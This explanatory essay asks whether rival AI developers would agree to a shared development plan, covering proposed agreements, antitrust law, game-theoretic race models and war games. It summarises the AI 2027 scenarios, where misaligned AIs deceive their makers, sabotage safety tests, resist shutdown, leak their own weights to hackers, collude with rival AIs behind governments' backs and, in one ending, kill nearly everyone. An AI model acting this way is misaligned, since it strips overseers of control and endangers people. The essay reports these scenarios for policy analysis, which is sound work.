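# Would rival AI developers agree to a shared development plan?

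## What is a shared development plan, and who would have to agree to it?

A shared development plan is an agreement between rival AI developers on how fast they will build more capable systems, how safely, or under what joint rules. The rivals may be states or companies. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, with American developers ahead. A smaller body of work concerns the race among American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

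Suppose one project (the leader) is some months ahead of a rival (the follower). Each fears two outcomes. The first is losing the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Whoever controls such a system first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and humans can no longer correct or stop it. Moving faster makes a project less likely to lose the race but makes loss of control more likely. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described this dilemma in September 2026, days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved enough of the safety problem to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause: "We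 can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could also lead to war, because a state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right about China, the follower has less to give up than Bessent supposes.

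### Kinds of plan

Proposals range from a hotline to a treaty that stops AI development altogether. One of the weaker proposals comes from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, which wants the US and Chinese governments to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and agree in advance what kind of threat would justify slowing down. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a looser arrangement, a standing dialogue in which each side explains how it assesses and reduces particular risks, without negotiating, and perhaps promises to call if something urgent happens between meetings. The two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A hotline would require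 the side that is behind to disclose accidents, but it would not limit how fast that side builds.

Under common safety standards, both sides would test their models for the same dangerous capabilities and follow the same rules about the results, with no cap on how capable the models become. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing tests for two abilities, discovering new pathogens and evading a human operator's control, but warns that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. Meeting the standards would take the follower time and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI), but it may still overtake the leader. Joint safety research also belongs at this level of agreement. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed where every other plan fails, since no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI. They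 note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

A jointly raised ceiling limits capability itself. The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario, which was a forecast of an uncontrolled race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, explains how it would work. The two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Existing companies would go on training and selling models there, and both countries would raise the permitted level of capability in step. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human minds, and they would not allow superintelligence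 until 2040. Semafor reported this as a temporary pause, which fits the mid-2030s but not the years before, when the two countries would go as fast as they think safe. Both the leader and the follower would have to let foreign inspectors in and give up their chance of winning outright.

In a joint project, the rivals would build the most advanced systems together, in a single institution with a monopoly on building them. Rendall and colleagues trace the idea to the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The follower would have to close its own frontier programme and trust an institution it only partly controls. In exchange, it would share in everything the leader knows.

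The most restrictive plan is a full halt, which would require a developer that is behind to stop before it catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. It proposes reaching the final agreement in stages because its authors accept that nobody will sign it right away.

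But a stronger plan can be better for the follower. A hotline lets the leader extend its lead, while a halt keeps the gap as it is. Under a common ceiling, the follower can catch up, which may be a better result than it could get by racing.

### Who can make the promise?

AI developers can only agree to a plan that their governments allow. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that American law may forbid a coordinated pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily treat agreements among competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their purpose. A coordinated pause has the form of such an agreement. Arguing that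 the pause is needed for safety may not be a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Act.

The features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, duties to notify, verification, penalties for defectors) would also prove that an agreement existed. Felstead considers it more defensible for each lab to contract separately with a shared auditor, but even then one firm's failed test would hold back another firm's product. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the department monitors collaboration between rival AI firms but left room for "creative solutions", which gives a company's lawyers little to rely on.

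Companies could also hold back without agreeing to anything. Felstead thinks a pause that each lab decides on for itself would raise little legal concern but also achieve little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the idea somewhat more theoretical support. It models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose how fast to develop and that both lose all future profits in a disaster. In the model, if the danger is great enough, both firms can keep holding back without a contract or government involvement. But the basic version assumes that each firm can see how capable the other's systems are.

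In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to do so, with a neutral party to check that everyone complied. A statute would provide that neutral party and also remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order to stop is not conspiring with its competitors.

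A state that signs a plan therefore has to bind its companies, and the American government has shown that it can do some of this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called these episodes improvised regulation by an administration that publicly opposed regulation. Both episodes concerned access to finished models, but most of the plans above would also have to cover training runs, which happen inside a company's own data centres where outsiders cannot easily see them. Governments do have one physical means of controlling training, which is the supply of chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and Astral Codex Ten regards all of them as within reach of the American or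 Chinese government.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Arguments about whether rivals would agree usually use ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when every player has chosen a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing course alone.

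Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is a stable outcome, or equilibrium, but the theory does not predict which shop they will end up at.

The simplest game applied to AI has two players, A and B, who can each hold back or race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign numerical payoffs to the outcomes. Their first version, a prisoner's dilemma, shows how they think advocates of racing see the world. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

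| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because A does better by racing even when A is certain that B will hold back.

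Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is more dangerous and its prize less certain than advocates believe. They therefore arrive at different payoffs, which make the situation a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best response to restraint is restraint, since 5 beats 3. A's best response to racing is still racing, since 1 beats 0. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which of them A should aim for depends on what A expects of B. With these numbers A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is better than one in three. (That threshold moves with the numbers, and the authors ask readers to take only their order seriously.)

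A player in the prisoner's dilemma would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, while in the trust dilemma its preference is reversed. The paper cuts the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, but with that change alone, racing would still be a player's best response whatever its rival did. The argument therefore depends on two other changes. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage, and raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the risks and brings benefits of its own. Someone who rejects both of these changes can agree that a race is terribly dangerous and still conclude that each side should race.

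Chicken is a game in which both players do worst if they both race, so each wants to race if the other will give way, and to give way otherwise.

### Offering, signing and keeping

In the tables, both players choose once, at the same time. A real plan would come about in steps, and it could fail at any of them.

Someone has to propose a shared plan, and a leading developer that expects to win may see no reason to. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic has also said it would pause if its rivals verifiably paused. These positions are compatible, but anyone who holds both will probably offer terms that protect the lead, and a developer that is behind may not like those terms.

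Whether the follower signs depends on what it would get by refusing. A follower that expects to lose the race should find an enforced tie attractive. Plan A gives this as one reason to think China would accept, according to Astral Codex Ten. A follower that expects to catch up anyway, or believes it could stop the leader by other means, has less reason to sign.

A party that signs the plan may not keep to it, because signing can be a way to gain an advantage in the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a case where two states enter an agreement and one later defects and restarts the race. The defector improves its chance of winning, but both sides lose the safety that the agreement gave them. If one side can foresee that the other will some day have the power and the motive to defect, the bargain may collapse before anyone signs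 it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

The two standard remedies are verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying, and enforcement, which changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of slightly more than 1 on whoever races alone would bring that payoff below 3 and turn the game into a trust dilemma. But the other side has to detect cheating before it can punish it, and delays in detection help the cheater. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, restraint became harder to sustain. The longer the period, the larger the lead a firm could build before its rival could respond.

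## What do rivals do in published scenarios and war games?

The payoff tables above give each side a single move. In scenarios, which are detailed stories about the near future, and war games, in which people play governments and companies, a rival can make an offer, get turned down and try something else. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the year before Plan A. It follows two invented companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which trails it. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to stop and reassess in the slowdown ending.

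The authors wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then discarding the draft and starting over. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The scenario is good evidence of which moves a well-informed group finds believable, but not of how likely those moves are, because dozens of guesses would have to come true in a row and the authors call much of it guesswork.

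### DeepCent before the vote

In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. It relies on smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips it has bought, and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has never much trusted software companies, but he decides to race. He nationalises Chinese AI research, merges the best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to one protected site beside a nuclear power plant.

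In *AI 2027*, China cannot close the gap by racing harder, so in February 2027 its spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. An attacker with an insider's credentials makes about 25 servers leak roughly 4 percent of the file each, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because the Chinese have already cut their main site off from outside networks. Both sides also move military forces around Taiwan.

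DeepCent can't repeat the theft, because OpenBrain improves its security and the Americans catch the last Chinese spy, so it has to train its own models from then on. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind by August 2027. That is a bigger lead for OpenBrain than it would normally be, because AI systems now do most of the research on both sides, speeding up OpenBrain's progress 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, while American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. New American export controls on chips make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

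In AI 2027, doves in Beijing want to try stealing model weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China is also interested in an arms control treaty because it is afraid of losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. Officials in Washington have thought about what such a treaty might contain and how to monitor it, but they would rather widen their lead.

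The Americans won't negotiate because they are ahead, but they consider their two-month lead too small to slow down on their own. When OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, the company's newest model, is misaligned (it has goals its developers did not intend), they ask the company to shelve it. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is right behind and that a pause could hand China the lead.

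### One refusal and one stalemate

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a still more capable successor, Agent-5. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind and China is desperate for a mutual slowdown. The General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI systems may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the president agrees.

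In the scenario, China, the follower, would accept a shared plan, or at least a pause, but the United States turns it down. This is the closest the scenario comes to showing directly whether a follower would agree. It never lists China's concessions, however, so we can't tell whether China would have given up anything it wasn't about to lose anyway.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China is in a stronger position but still gets no deal. OpenBrain gathers enough evidence to shut down Agent-4 and builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20-fold, and DeepCent, the Chinese developer, catches up. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute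 to OpenBrain. Their leaders accept this in return for concessions, including places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's.

By December 2027, American and Chinese AIs are similarly capable. In earlier years a brilliant human idea could make up for a shortage of chips, but now AIs do all the research, and the side with more compute can run more of them and more experiments. Although its AIs are not behind, China increasingly fears that the Americans will build a lead it can never close. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one.

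Diplomats debate five options:

- They could do nothing.
- They could go to war.
- They could stop AI development altogether.
- They could merge their research into a single international project.
- They could set up an international regulator, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor whether systems are aligned and whether they have military uses.

Both countries have already been working on the technical means to enforce an agreement. What they end up doing is nothing.

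In their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the main problem political and give two reasons. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty, although the engineers think they might. The second reason seems partly technical, since better inspections might be enough for a government that would sign once it trusted them. They will not help if a government fears looking weak. In that case, the two leaders need a way to announce a deal that humiliates neither. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say which reason was decisive, though a negotiator would need to know.

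Afterwards the United States tightens export controls and requires tamper-resistant devices, including location tracking, in all chips. An agreement could have used these tools, but China gets nothing in return for them.

### A follower that cannot afford to slow down

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent knows in January 2028 what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for an alignment method that is quick to apply and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts on each side of the Pacific say they have one. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking, and DeepCent picks a method that looks sound to everyone present but fails.

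This episode may need fewer special assumptions than any other in the scenario, since nobody acts in bad faith and no exotic technology is involved. DeepCent takes the danger seriously but adopts only the safety measures that require no sacrifice. It is in the position of a player in the trust dilemma above who would gladly hold back alongside its rival but gets the worst payoff by holding back alone.

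The Americans, meanwhile, have a chance to propose a deal. In February 2028 Safer-3, a later model that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, gives the president three options. The United States could keep its AIs confined and let China overtake it. It could race hard and eventually crush China. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants, with less risk of war and more time to be careful. The president decides to race, reasoning that China may not go to war and that, if it does, there will probably be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. By this point Safer-3 speeds up American research 200-fold, DeepCent-1 speeds up Chinese research 150-fold, and American sabotage is slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent.

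A leader that believes a deal will still be possible later has less reason to offer one now. If the president had thought this was the last chance for a deal, the choice would have been harder.

When the two governments meet again in June, the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2, the newest Chinese model, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick. The Americans then suggest a series of tests that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, which find nothing wrong. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, given how long it has been in charge of security there, and the talks make no further progress.

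The June talks raise a difficulty for Rendall and colleagues, who hope that rivals can at least cooperate on safety research. The Americans' warning is true, they give it honestly, and China would benefit from believing it, but to the Chinese it looks exactly like an attempt to get the weights.

### The deals that the AIs make

In both endings the two countries do sign an agreement in the end, and in both it is AIs that work out the terms.

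In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4, the American superintelligence, in July 2028 without its Chinese masters' knowledge. It admits, in a form it could easily deny, that it is completely misaligned and does not care about China. It wants power, compute and interesting research tasks, more or less forever, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded and that it works for its American masters. The two then divide the resources in space by something like a game-theoretic calculation, and Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 leaves Earth to Safer-4 and, in return for a few percent more of the resources in space, agrees that Safer-4 may replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

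The two AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. To enforce it, they will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to uphold the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each country will swap its old chips for the new ones while the other monitors. Consensus-1 will secretly enforce the AIs' private bargain too. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a mutually acceptable peace treaty.

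Kokotajlo and colleagues consider in a footnote whether the Americans could simply tell the Chinese what was going on. By then AIs might be able to build excellent lie detectors, and American leaders could use one to show they were telling the truth. But China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and one built by Chinese AIs might be rigged. The White House also has little reason to tell China, because it has just learned of a bargain that suits it very well. Both governments sign a deal because the AIs have made a convincing case that each side can check the other, the pace of change worries people, and the public wants one.

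The chip exchange is a serious answer to the commitment problem. Both sides gradually upgrade their data centres to run a new AI, Consensus-1, on the same schedule, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. If one country defects when the exchange is 30 percent complete, it must fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Inspectors don't have to find every hidden data centre, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country's own machines will hunt for the hidden ones. However, the exchange requires an AI that both sides can rely on to enforce what they signed, and the Chinese government has no way of checking that it is getting one.

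The Chinese government signs the treaty and keeps it. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless coup follows, which the superintelligences on both sides had been planning for years.

The race ending has a similar treaty and a worse result. DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 are both misaligned, and in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own military that the other country is building terrible new weapons. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the superintelligences propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which would be programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two countries change over their chips under international monitoring. According to the text, the deal is a sham because the compromise, though real, is between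 two misaligned AIs that did not want to fight each other. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

These agreements come easily because the parties want different things. DeepCent-2 has no interest in Earth or the people on it, so Safer-4 can give it a share of space and keep the rest. The American and Chinese governments both want security and influence on the same planet, and they have much less to trade. The scenario therefore says little about what two loyal AIs would have settled on. It says even less about what human negotiators would settle on, because in both endings their own attempts at a deal come to nothing. (The two countries do strike a deal in Plan A, but that is a recommendation.)

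*AI 2027 Response* argues that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI are too unequal in power to cooperate as the race ending describes, and that bargaining between them would involve too much friction. Inequality alone is a weak objection, because in the slowdown ending the stronger AI gives the weaker one a smaller share to avoid a fight. The objection about friction is better, since each AI has to believe what the other tells it about its goals, and a misaligned AI has a strong reason to lie. The critique also argues that a two-sided race is too simple, because other large American companies would probably keep competing, and their political influence would make it harder for the government to take them over.

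### A closer race among American companies

The AI Futures Project addressed that second complaint itself in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, while DeepCent trails by more than six months. The other deliberate change is that Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down.

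None of the three companies proposes a common plan. Each assumes it will lose to its domestic competitors if it slows down. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable, which makes misbehaviour easier to catch, and falls behind because readable reasoning is less efficient. NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company withdraws the product and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent. As OpenBrain pulls further ahead, NeuroMorph's chief executive privately discusses a merger with the head of Elaris so that together they can reach superintelligence first. The two more cautious companies merge after a leaked memo reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned. OpenBrain slows down only when the president orders it to shut down Agent-4 and later moves most of its compute to Elaris.

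By then Agent-4 has secretly let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and China takes the lead for the first time. When the American government publishes its evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, Chinese experts do not believe it, partly because their own disloyal AI steers them away from that conclusion. Many decide that Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. In the June talks of *AI 2027*, a true safety warning likewise fails because it comes from a rival.

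The variant also includes an American offer to other countries that are behind in AI. Agent-4 publishes its own weights and invites governments to run it. In response, the United States sets aside 15 percent of its AI compute for countries that let American auditors check their large data centres for traces of Agent-4, and it opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies also get limited votes on major decisions, and they accept quickly. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the offer even though it is unusually generous, because it would leave them dependent on American systems and they can run Agent-4 themselves instead.

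In the scenario, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates in December 2027. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has narrowly regained its lead and is tempted to ignore them, but its AI, Elara-3, persuades it to make a deal. Meanwhile, Agent-4 and the Chinese model, Deep-2, have offered Elara-3 a private deal. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages 25 percent for the United States and its allies. The two disloyal AIs get more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and would rather take a small share than risk everything.

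By the end of the year the United States, China and a few other countries have signed an arms control treaty. Chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year to make, so the signatories rely on cruder methods for the first months. They shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes training impossible. The economy suffers badly, and some people talk of pulling out of the treaty. Once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

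| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the treaty | 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| AIs that settle the terms | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| AIs loyal to their own government | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Fate of the Chinese government | Dies with nearly everyone else | Falls in a coup around 2030 | Falls in the following decades |

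*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so these are not three separate findings that point the same way. In the commentary, the author describes first trying an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, and running into problems with both. The author does not know whether those problems reflect a lack of imagination or something real. The commentary also says that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, followed by a world war, and that the version in which it holds was easier to write.

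The commentary explains why a deal needs a mechanism. For each disloyal AI, the best policy would be to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 can trust each other because neither can seize power alone. That stops being enough once one side might suddenly pull ahead, so they turn to shutdowns, inspections and finally Consensus-1. Human governments in a fast race would face the same temptation to defect, but they would not have a Consensus-1.

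### War games

A scenario's authors write both sides' moves, whereas a war game can have different people play each side, so that one can refuse an agreement. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it does not report how many of the exercises ended in an agreement. Because the exercises were used to develop the scenario, they can't also serve as an independent check on it.

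The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run a larger series called "Day After AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) says that participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means. Girven, writing for the RAND initiative that runs the series, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, four times and wrote a separate report on it.

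The players form a mock Principals Committee, the group of senior National Security Council officials who advise the American president, and recommend what the United States should do. This design is useful for studying how Washington might react, including whether Americans under pressure would think of making Beijing an offer. But the committee has no Chinese members, so a session can't show whether China would accept the offer or keep to it.

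Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, comes closer to the question. Its players represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, so someone plays the follower, and companies can pursue different aims from their governments. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that international agreements were a recurring pattern, as was trouble making them robust. Players cast as rivals therefore reach deals often enough for facilitators to notice, whereas neither government in *AI 2027* manages to reach one without its AIs. Players risk very little by signing, though, because they don't have to let foreign inspectors into a real data centre or explain the concession to an angry public. In *AI 2027*, looking weak is one of the two things that stop the diplomats in December 2027.

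## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent would lose too much by slowing down alone. Formal models of the race help identify when a developer is in that position. A shared plan needs penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but good inspections may be enough if it is a trust dilemma.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Much of the later work starts from this model. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

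A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if it is careful, but when µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by cutting safety.

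Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. The equilibrium level of safety follows in a few steps:

1. Both teams choose the same s, so each wins half the time.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
3. Winning gives the team s on average, and losing gives it s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut in safety gains it ε × se/µ.
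4. The team would have won half the time anyway. In those cases its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2.
5. Neither team wants to change course when the gain equals the cost. That happens when se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e). If this comes out above 1, both teams choose total safety.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, both teams choose s = 1/2, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team can expect a payoff of 1/4. Each could expect 1/2 if both chose total safety. But a team that then cut its safety by a small amount ε would gain ε from its better chance of winning and lose only ε/2 from the added risk of disaster, so the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. If skill mattered twice as much (µ = 2), or the teams disliked each other half as much (e = 1/2), both would choose total safety without any agreement.

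With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ/(en). A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team in a crowded race probably won't win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With five teams and e = µ = 1, safety falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect in a model of companies that divide resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed and a disaster becomes more likely.

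Knowing more about a rival can also make things worse. Suppose both teams can see that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap Δ. The follower can still win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, but its AI then avoids disaster with only that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, which rises with the size of its lead. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

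If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. With two teams, a team of capability c chooses a safety of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
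|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

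This complicates the case for rivals opening their laboratories to each other. If inspectors reveal that the follower is close behind and the race continues, the leader has a reason to take fewer precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. A possible solution is to let inspectors check safety measures without revealing how capable the systems are. They also recommend merging teams to reduce their number and perhaps their enmity, which is an argument for a joint project.

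### Two countries and the cost of haste

In that model, every team is already trying to build the AI and can only decide how careful to be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this leaves out what motivates countries to invest in a race. In their own model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

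In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

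Suppose being first is worth 100 (A), being second is worth 20 (B), and a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance (x) of being first. If both hold back, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76 minus c, where c is its expected loss from the danger of accelerating. If c is less than 16, accelerating is tempting and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 16, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In general, the threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B). A shared plan becomes easier to keep if the danger grows, if the prize for being first shrinks, or if accelerating does less to improve a country's chances.

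But c affects the decision only while the rival is holding back. Once the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whether or not the other country accelerates too. In the example, holding back then yields 44 − c and accelerating yields 60 − c, so accelerating is better by 16 however great the danger is. In this model, fear of the danger can keep both countries holding back if neither has accelerated, but it gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival has accelerated.

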